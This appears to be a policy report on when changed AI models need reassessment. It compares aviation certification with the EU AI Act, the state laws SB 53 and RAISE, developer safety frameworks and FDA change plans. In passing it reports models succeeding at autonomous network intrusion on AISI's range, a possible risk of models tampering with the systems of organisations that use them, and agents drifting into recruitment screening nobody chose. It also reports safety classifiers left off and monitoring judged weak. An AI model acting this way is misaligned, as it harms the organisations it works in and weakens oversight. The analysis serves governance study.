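### From no successes to every run

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

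Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI secured it well and, unlike in its earlier networks, did not plant a way in. The models received an objective and no human help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes other conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one Windows security feature was off. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a real company.

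These conditions make it hard to predict how the models would do against a real, defended company. But they are unlikely to explain the difference between the models, because all three faced the same network.

The three were separate new models, not updates to one already in use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model", although its number suggests a minor revision. They also weren't equivalent products, since GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Willison's price list. AISI's results therefore show what a customer might get by switching to the developer's newest top model, not how much a single model can gain from an update.

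The jump from no successes to complete success probably also exaggerates the underlying improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs 30 steps in a row and that one failure ends it:

90% success at each step: 0.90³⁰ ≈ 4% of attacks succeed

99% success at each step: 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% of attacks succeed

In a real attack, a model can retry a failed step, but small gains in reliability still have a larger effect on long tasks. Shorter tests showed a more gradual change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

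AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release on 17 November. OpenAI believes some early reviewers missed last-minute improvements to the model (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If the copy AISI tested also lacked these improvements, AISI's results apply to a slightly different model from the one released.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

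AI developers move much faster than aircraft makers. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, according to TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. The sequence took less than five months, about as long as AISI needed to build its Zero Energy network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". By contrast, the FAA approved the 787 almost seven years after Boeing first told it about the lithium-ion batteries.

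Outsiders also have far more freedom to change an AI system than an airliner. When a company other than Airbus wanted to put lithium batteries in A330s, it first had to satisfy special conditions from the FAA. A business that gives a chatbot access to its payment system may not need anyone's permission. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can at least close that business's account. But AISI warns that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

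Some of the new abilities appear in no specification, which is the hardest difference for an approver to deal with. Boeing's engineers chose how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so there was a number for reviewers to check, even if some never saw the final one. An AI developer has no comparable specification for how well a model can break into networks, and has to find out by testing.

Davidson and colleagues suggested keeping a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model's measured capabilities reach the level considered dangerous. This seems wise, but no single buffer size suits every model, because a new scaffold may add 6 points to one model's score and 28 to another's. A buffer based only on complete attacks could also fail without warning, since the score may stay near zero and then jump. Testers would get earlier warning by also measuring how reliably a model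 completes each step of an attack.

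## When the law treats an updated AI system as a new one

In the European Union, connecting an AI system to new tools or replacing its model can make it legally a new system. Whoever made the change, even a customer, may then have to repeat the approval process. The EU's AI Act contains one test for systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and the European Commission applies another, based on computation, to general-purpose models. Neither directly measures how much more the changed system can do.

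### The test for high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Others do jobs listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

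Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. In the current text, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, a change counts if all of these are true:

- Somebody makes it after the system has gone on sale or into use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

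The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. Providers therefore partly determine which later changes require a new assessment. A vendor that describes its product as ranking applicants for shop jobs will probably need a new assessment sooner than one that describes it as ranking applicants for any job. But the second vendor has to show at the outset that its product works for other jobs too, such as accounting.

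A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current user will keep using it. For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Commission can later require outside assessors for these uses.

Article 25 covers changes made by someone other than the provider. A customer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, as does a customer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider loses that role but must help the new provider, for instance by handing over documentation and disclosing known ways the system fails. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Fines for breaching a provider's obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is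 higher. A retailer that reconfigures a vendor's software could therefore face these fines.

### Later dates and missing guidelines

These duties do not bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, mentions only one finished standard, on quality management.

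Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act's preamble treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A vendor that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years by not changing its design significantly. Aviation companies warned of a similar incentive to avoid changes when they opposed a stricter Changed Product Rule.

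The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but sets no deadline. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the draft guidelines it released in May concern only which systems count as high-risk.

### A recruitment tool that keeps changing

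There are no official guidelines, but *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to hypothetical cases. The paper is from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include companies, regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input for the paper, though its author, Daniel Schnurr, takes full responsibility for the content.

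In the main example, a retailer buys a system that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeding in performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that recommends candidates from video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate the changes. The retailer would probably struggle to argue otherwise, because the system now has a second high-risk use, relies on a new kind of data, and judges people from video, which brings risks that ranking CVs did not.

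The answer is less clear when CERRE considers smaller changes separately. Suppose the retailer leaves the software alone but uses it for every job it advertises. The vendor assessed the system only for entry-level jobs, and a profile that suits shelf-stackers may be useless for choosing a pharmacist. But Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has changed only which jobs it uses the system for. Both uses also fall under recruitment, and CERRE finds the Act ambiguous about expansion within a single listed use. The case for a new assessment seems stronger if the vendor's documents name the jobs, since that limit would mean very little if the retailer could exceed it without a new assessment.

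Routine retraining is easier to judge if the vendor planned for it. Suppose the HR department periodically retrains the system on the past twelve months of applications. If the vendor covered this in its initial assessment, and the results stay within the limits it set, the retailer has not made a substantial modification. Without such a plan, it depends on whether retraining has affected compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system shortlisted 30% of men and 29% of women when the vendor assessed it, and 31% and 26% after retraining. The overall rate has barely changed, but the gap between men and women has grown from one percentage point to five. The definition gives no figure for how large the gap must be to count.

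The retailer could also use the vendor's controls to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. No code or training data changes, but different people get interviews. The test under the Act is what the provider foresaw in the conformity assessment, so it isn't enough that the vendor expected customers to use the controls. A slider that runs from 0 to 100 is no evidence that anyone tested every position. It would be sensible to treat a setting as planned only if the assessment covered it. A vendor could avoid the dispute by restricting the controls to settings it has tested.

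In CERRE's last variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. The vendor is already the provider, so the only question is whether it must assess the system again. Because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, an unplanned replacement with this effect seems the most likely of the four variants to require a new assessment.

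The Act's word "affected" covers improvements as well as losses, but a vendor could still argue that a more accurate model needs no new assessment. The Act's concept of substantial modification comes from older EU product law, and under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to that law, the test is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Accepting the vendor's argument without tests would be risky, because a recruitment model could improve on average while getting worse for older applicants.

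CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and to exclude routine updates from the definition. Its corporate members would presumably welcome this, but there is a good reason for it, because a very broad definition would discourage vendors from fixing their products. The paper also suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. The Act's wording may already help a little, because it refers to the initial assessment, a fixed point of comparison like the one some aviation regulators want. But it also refers to a single change, so a vendor could judge each update only by its own effects.

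### When the change is in another company's product

Another CERRE example shows a gap that better definitions would not close. A hospital uses AI systems from several vendors. One system rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set its alarm limits afterwards, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, under a plan it declared in advance, so the change is probably not substantial.

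Suppose the old version rated 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new version rates 120. At least 80 patients who would have had the tighter alarm limits no longer get them. The new ratings may well be more accurate, but the second vendor chose its limits to suit the old ones. Nobody has modified the alarm system, so under the test, nobody has a reason to reassess it.

Aviation handles this better, because the FAA requires an applicant to examine every area a change affects, and one manufacturer is responsible for the whole aircraft. The hospital's vendors are each responsible for their own product. CERRE also finds that the Act does not appear to directly require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider about the change, and that provider may know little about how customers use the system.

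### General-purpose systems have no assessed purpose

A chatbot sold for general use has usually not gone through a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose to compare with a later use, and the test for substantial modifications cannot be applied. Instead, under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider.

This works well when the customer makes a deliberate decision. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a chatbot and builds a tool on it that filters job applicants into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the model.

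The rule works less well when a system's purpose changes gradually. Suppose a company gives all its employees a chatbot. People in HR use it to summarise CVs, and some begin asking it to compare candidates' skills and experience, though they still rank the candidates themselves. Nobody decided to introduce a high-risk system. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers, while a high one would let the chatbot do most of the selection as long as a person typed the final list.

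Agents make this harder. A provider might add planning and tools to a chatbot that a company has connected to its internal systems. If someone then asks the agent to help fill a vacancy, it could screen applicants as one step in the task, although no one chose to use it for recruitment. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour, and asks the Commission to clarify who would be responsible.

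The Commission's draft guidelines from May partly answer this question. Datalawgy, a commentator's newsletter, reports in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the Commission would count high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's own examples promoted them. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

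This would give many general-purpose systems a purpose in law, but it would not by itself provide the test results that make a baseline useful. Providers may also respond by excluding every high-risk use. Responsibility would then move to customers, who usually know much less about the model.

### One third of the original computation

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. The rules for the models are already in force. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

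A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a rule of thumb for deciding when. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that it does if the modifier uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations:

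10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Hardly any modification comes close to this threshold. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, which here would be under 10²³ operations, at least 33 times below the threshold. Fine-tuning with much less computation can still add a lot of capability, as it did with Toolformer. Tools, scaffolding and longer working time involve no training, so a company could add tools every week and never meet the test. If the hospital's supplier had used a model of this size, giving it the ability to order scans would have added no training computation.

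The rule is practical partly because computation is easier to count than capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers who build on existing models. Crossing the threshold has fairly limited consequences, because the new provider has to document only its modification and the new training data. If the original model was among the most capable, the European Commission (2025) also expects the new provider to notify it. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

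If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original model took, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, as Freshfields explains. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the true threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is 50 times the substitute figure. A modifier could therefore become a provider after using much less computation because the original developer kept its figures secret.

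The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the developer's further training is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. As the provider, the developer must still keep its documentation up to date and track the total computation. If it trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁴, the total passes 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The developer then has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. When it should test the model again is mainly a matter for the EU's code of practice.

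A developer above that level can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk. A developer that succeeds must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. This rule is much closer to aviation's "assumptions used for certification" than the one-third test is, because a new capability could undermine the decision no matter how little computation it took.

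### California and New York

Two US states use the idea of a substantially modified model to decide when developers must publish information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

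The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A developer could choose a better criterion than computation, such as a rise in a model's ability to break into networks. It could also choose one that hardly any update would meet, though outsiders could read the criterion and object.

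New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, requires a report on substantially modified models. Neither state requires a developer to get official approval before releasing such a model.

### How the tests differ from aviation's

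| Test | What it measures | Baseline | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's Changed Product Rule | How far the change departs from the approved design, and what it affects | The approved configuration, taking account of earlier related changes | The FAA, on the applicant's proposal |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Whether an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the purpose | The initial conformity assessment | The provider, or the customer making the change |
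| Commission's one-third test | Computation used for the modification | Computation used to train the original model | The company modifying the model |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own criteria specify | The existing version of the model | The developer |

The last column probably matters most. The FAA classifies a change before it approves the modified aircraft. Under the AI Act, a vendor or customer first judges whether a change to its own recruitment software is substantial, and it saves money if it concludes that the change is not. National authorities can disagree, but they may not hear of the change until something has gone wrong. An outside decision-maker can also make mistakes, as the FAA approved the 737 MAX while some of its staff had an outdated understanding of MCAS.

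In one respect, the AI Act's test for a "substantial" change is stricter than the FAA's. The FAA reserves the term for changes that require a new type certificate, while under the AI Act a single new function can be enough if it affects compliance. The MAX needed only an amended certificate despite the addition of MCAS, but adding a comparable function to a high-risk AI system would probably require a new conformity assessment, because the function would act automatically and create a new hazard.

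The AI Act is more lenient than aviation rules about changes that the provider planned. An aircraft maker that always intended to build a longer version must still have the change classified when it applies to make it, but an AI provider does not need a new conformity assessment for a change it foresaw in the initial one. A vaguely worded plan could therefore exempt changes that nobody has properly examined.

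## When AI developers test a model again

The law mostly lets developers of general-purpose AI models decide when to test a model again. The largest developers make that decision under their own policies, called safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards, and describes how the developer will find out whether a model has reached one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework and can rewrite it themselves.

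### What prompts a new test

In the first edition of its safety policy, Anthropic planned to test a model again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. Google's first edition set the threshold at a sixfold increase, and OpenAI's at a twofold increase. Anthropic and Google also planned to test again every three months while they kept improving a model after its main training.

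Current triggers depend more on judgement. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This covers risks from automated research and from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

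OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new frontier models before release and to agents that substantially raise capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. It also applies when a significant change in how people can use an existing model makes the old safety report inapplicable. Letting customers fine-tune a model could be such a change. This last trigger is valuable because fine-tuning and new tools can add a lot of capability to an existing model.

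Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google DeepMind promises to look for them "throughout the model lifecycle". This promise is broad but includes no dates that outsiders could hold the company to.

Developers have good reason to test models on a fixed schedule as well as at each release. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company looked more promising than one assessment per model at release. Developers use models internally before selling them, sometimes for important work. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, to write software and generate training data.

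The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, combines both approaches. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reason to believe the original case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also send the EU's AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law.

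These triggers are less effective when a safeguard stops working. Anthropic's policy is generally to use its next risk report to disclose departures from the safeguards it has described. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had left its bioweapon classifiers, which screen chats for dangerous biology, switched off for contractors for 11 months, affecting 133 million exchanges. Testing the model's abilities would not have revealed this, because the classifiers don't change what the model can do.

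### Who decides, and what happens at a threshold

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of its competitors.

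In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group does the first review and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Google added a section on governance in April, but the newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore work for the company that wants to release it, whereas an aircraft maker has to persuade the FAA.

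The judgement is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The current version of that threshold has two alternative tests. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed has a specific meaning here. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress fits two such years into one:

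9 × 9 = 81 times in a year

Crossing this threshold would not automatically stop Anthropic's work. The company plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development, improve its security and assess its models' behaviour systematically. It must also get an outside review if it removes so much from the public risk report that readers cannot judge the conclusions.

Of OpenAI's two main levels, "High" requires adequate safeguards before a model's release, and "Critical" also requires them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, partly from tests over the previous few days. Telling the public within a day was commendable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later, so the safeguards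 it relied on either existed already or took less than a month to finish. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that its own tests supported the Critical rating.

### How much an ability can grow between tests

A developer that tests every few months has to raise the alarm before a model becomes dangerous, because the ability may keep growing until the next test. If an ability doubles every d months and the next test is t months away:

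growth between tests = 2^(t/d)

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(t/d)

For an ability that doubles every four months, with tests every six:

growth = 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

alarm level = 1 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 35% of the dangerous level

If the company instead set its alarm at 50%, a model that scored just under 50% would pass. Its ability could reach the dangerous level about four months later, two months before the next test.

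One of the best-known growth rates comes from METR, which measures the length of the longest software tasks that models complete at least half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In METR's January 2026 figures, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, about every four months since 2024, and about every three months in the 2025 data alone. METR cautions that trends over short periods are unreliable, but a developer choosing a safety margin should probably still take the fastest rate seriously.

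| Doubling time | Alarm level, 3 months between tests | 6 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 30% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 20% |

The last column is relevant to people outside Anthropic. A risk report may describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, so the latest full public report can be seven months out of date when the next one appears. Anthropic's staff can test more often than the company publishes these reports.

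In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. It said that its most recent evaluations had been three days late and that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. In the same revision it dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, because the science could not support a precise figure. Each decision was reasonable, but they fit together poorly, because the longer interval called for a larger margin and Anthropic no longer specified one. With a four-month doubling time, the change from three months to six lowers the alarm level from 59% to 35% of the threshold.

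The interval would also need to change if AI research sped up. If progress became twice as fast, as in Anthropic's threshold, an ability that used to double every four months would double every two. It could then grow eightfold between tests six months apart, and the alarm level would fall to 12.5%.

This calculation assumes that danger rises in proportion to the measured ability, which is doubtful. A model that can finish software tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as likely to help someone build a weapon. Success rates on long attacks can also stay near zero and then rise quickly, as they did on the British institute's hardest simulated network. Many tests report a percentage, and a score above 50% cannot double. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is, so "35% of it" is only a rough estimate.

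Some tests are also too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on other evidence. A developer cannot set an alarm at 35% of the dangerous level if its test cannot measure ability that high.

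The formula is based on smooth growth in capabilities, but users mostly get new abilities in steps, when a developer releases a model. If a step is large, testing before release matters more than the interval between tests. The calculation is therefore most useful for rejecting testing schedules that are clearly too slow.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model would tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation using it. Anthropic attributed the increase to cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, according to SiliconANGLE.

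In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

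The timing of the next test matters more if a model is safe because it cannot do much harm. That reason weakens with every gain in capability, whereas good safeguards might protect people from a stronger model too.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples that the public version left out, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

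METR had much more access for its next review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because the policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted report only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

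Readers cannot easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, including for safety, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself described as open to several interpretations. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Even if that is correct, faster development alone does not meet the threshold, which also requires a particular baseline and a link to automated research.

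The two reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after 15 July. An ability that doubles every four months would have grown by about 70% by the first review and 90% by the second. Late reviews can still improve the next report. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

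### Releases without a timely report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, on 16 April. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it had not published a card at first because it considered the release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", although OpenAI advertised it as better at coding than its predecessor.

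Both companies may have tested these models well, but users could not check that, and both explanations depended on a label the developer had chosen. Calling a release "experimental" does little to protect people who can already use it. OpenAI's argument is more reasonable, since a full report on every minor model would waste effort. But the company should then publish enough evidence to show that the model is minor.

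### When the developer rewrites the requirements

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first edition of Anthropic's framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026.

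Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent, and the new risk reports have given outsiders more to examine.

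Anthropic still promises to delay development under some conditions. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe and it cannot yet match them. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether such a condition applies. The first condition looks unlikely to hold for long because several companies are close together at the frontier.

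Critics object partly to the rule and partly to the broken promise. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the change among reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also argued that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier, and that he listed costly safety measures Anthropic had taken, such as strong biological safeguards.

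Earlier editions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so changing the policy did not violate its wording. The warning also meant that the promise to pause was weakest when keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice.

There is a strong case for revising rules as knowledge grows when the revision changes how to measure a risk, as Anthropic's 2024 changes mostly did. Tests written in advance can miss new dangers, and a sixfold buffer offers little protection if nobody can measure it. Holding a company to a test that its own scientists consider useless would be like keeping the 70°C limit on the 787's batteries after finding that the cells heat themselves at 62°C.

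The February change was different, because Anthropic had concluded that pausing alone might not make the world safer, not that pausing was unnecessary for a dangerous model. This could be correct, particularly if its rivals were careless and would ignore its example. But a commercial competitor has an interest in reaching that conclusion, and a promise to pause is most useful when it binds a company that would prefer to continue. It would help to give a veto over such changes to a body that does not profit from the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

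Changes to the wording of a threshold are harder to classify. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research again on 8 July, a week before the date for which the August report assessed its models. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold on speed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic argued that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend might simply continue. The argument is sensible, but the revision came when the company's models were close enough to the threshold for METR to find it plausible that they had crossed it. A company also learns most about the faults in its wording when its models are near the threshold, so the timing alone does not show why Anthropic made the change.

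California's SB 53 puts some limits on how a large developer can rewrite its published framework. The state can fine the developer for not following the framework, and the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. But Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so its scaling policy remains voluntary. Calvin criticised the company's compliance framework for containing no binding rules on internal use. Making a framework enforceable can thus encourage a developer to promise less in the enforceable version.

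A rule from aviation could partly solve this problem. The FAA applies the rules in force on the date of the application, so an aircraft maker knows which edition it has to meet and cannot loosen it when a test goes badly. An AI developer could commit to the current edition of its framework when it starts training a model, and let later editions add requirements for that model but not remove any. Anthropic published five editions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so the rules for a single model could easily change several times before its release. Some of those changes strengthened oversight, for example by letting the trust demand an outside review, and this approach would still have allowed them.

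## Approving future changes in advance

A regulator that knows which updates a manufacturer plans can review them before they are built. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does this through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later release those changes without asking again, as long as each one passes the planned tests.

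The FDA proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025, and its summary of that edition lists the same three parts. The IMDRF, a group of medical device regulators from several countries, published common principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The principles are not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans at all.

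### The three parts of a plan

The first part lists the changes, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific ones that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data or supporting another model of camera. All must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states whether every hospital will get the same update or its own version, and whether people or software will make the changes. The FDA is willing to consider devices that update themselves, but it suggests setting boundaries on what they can change. The draft aviation standards rule out such devices.

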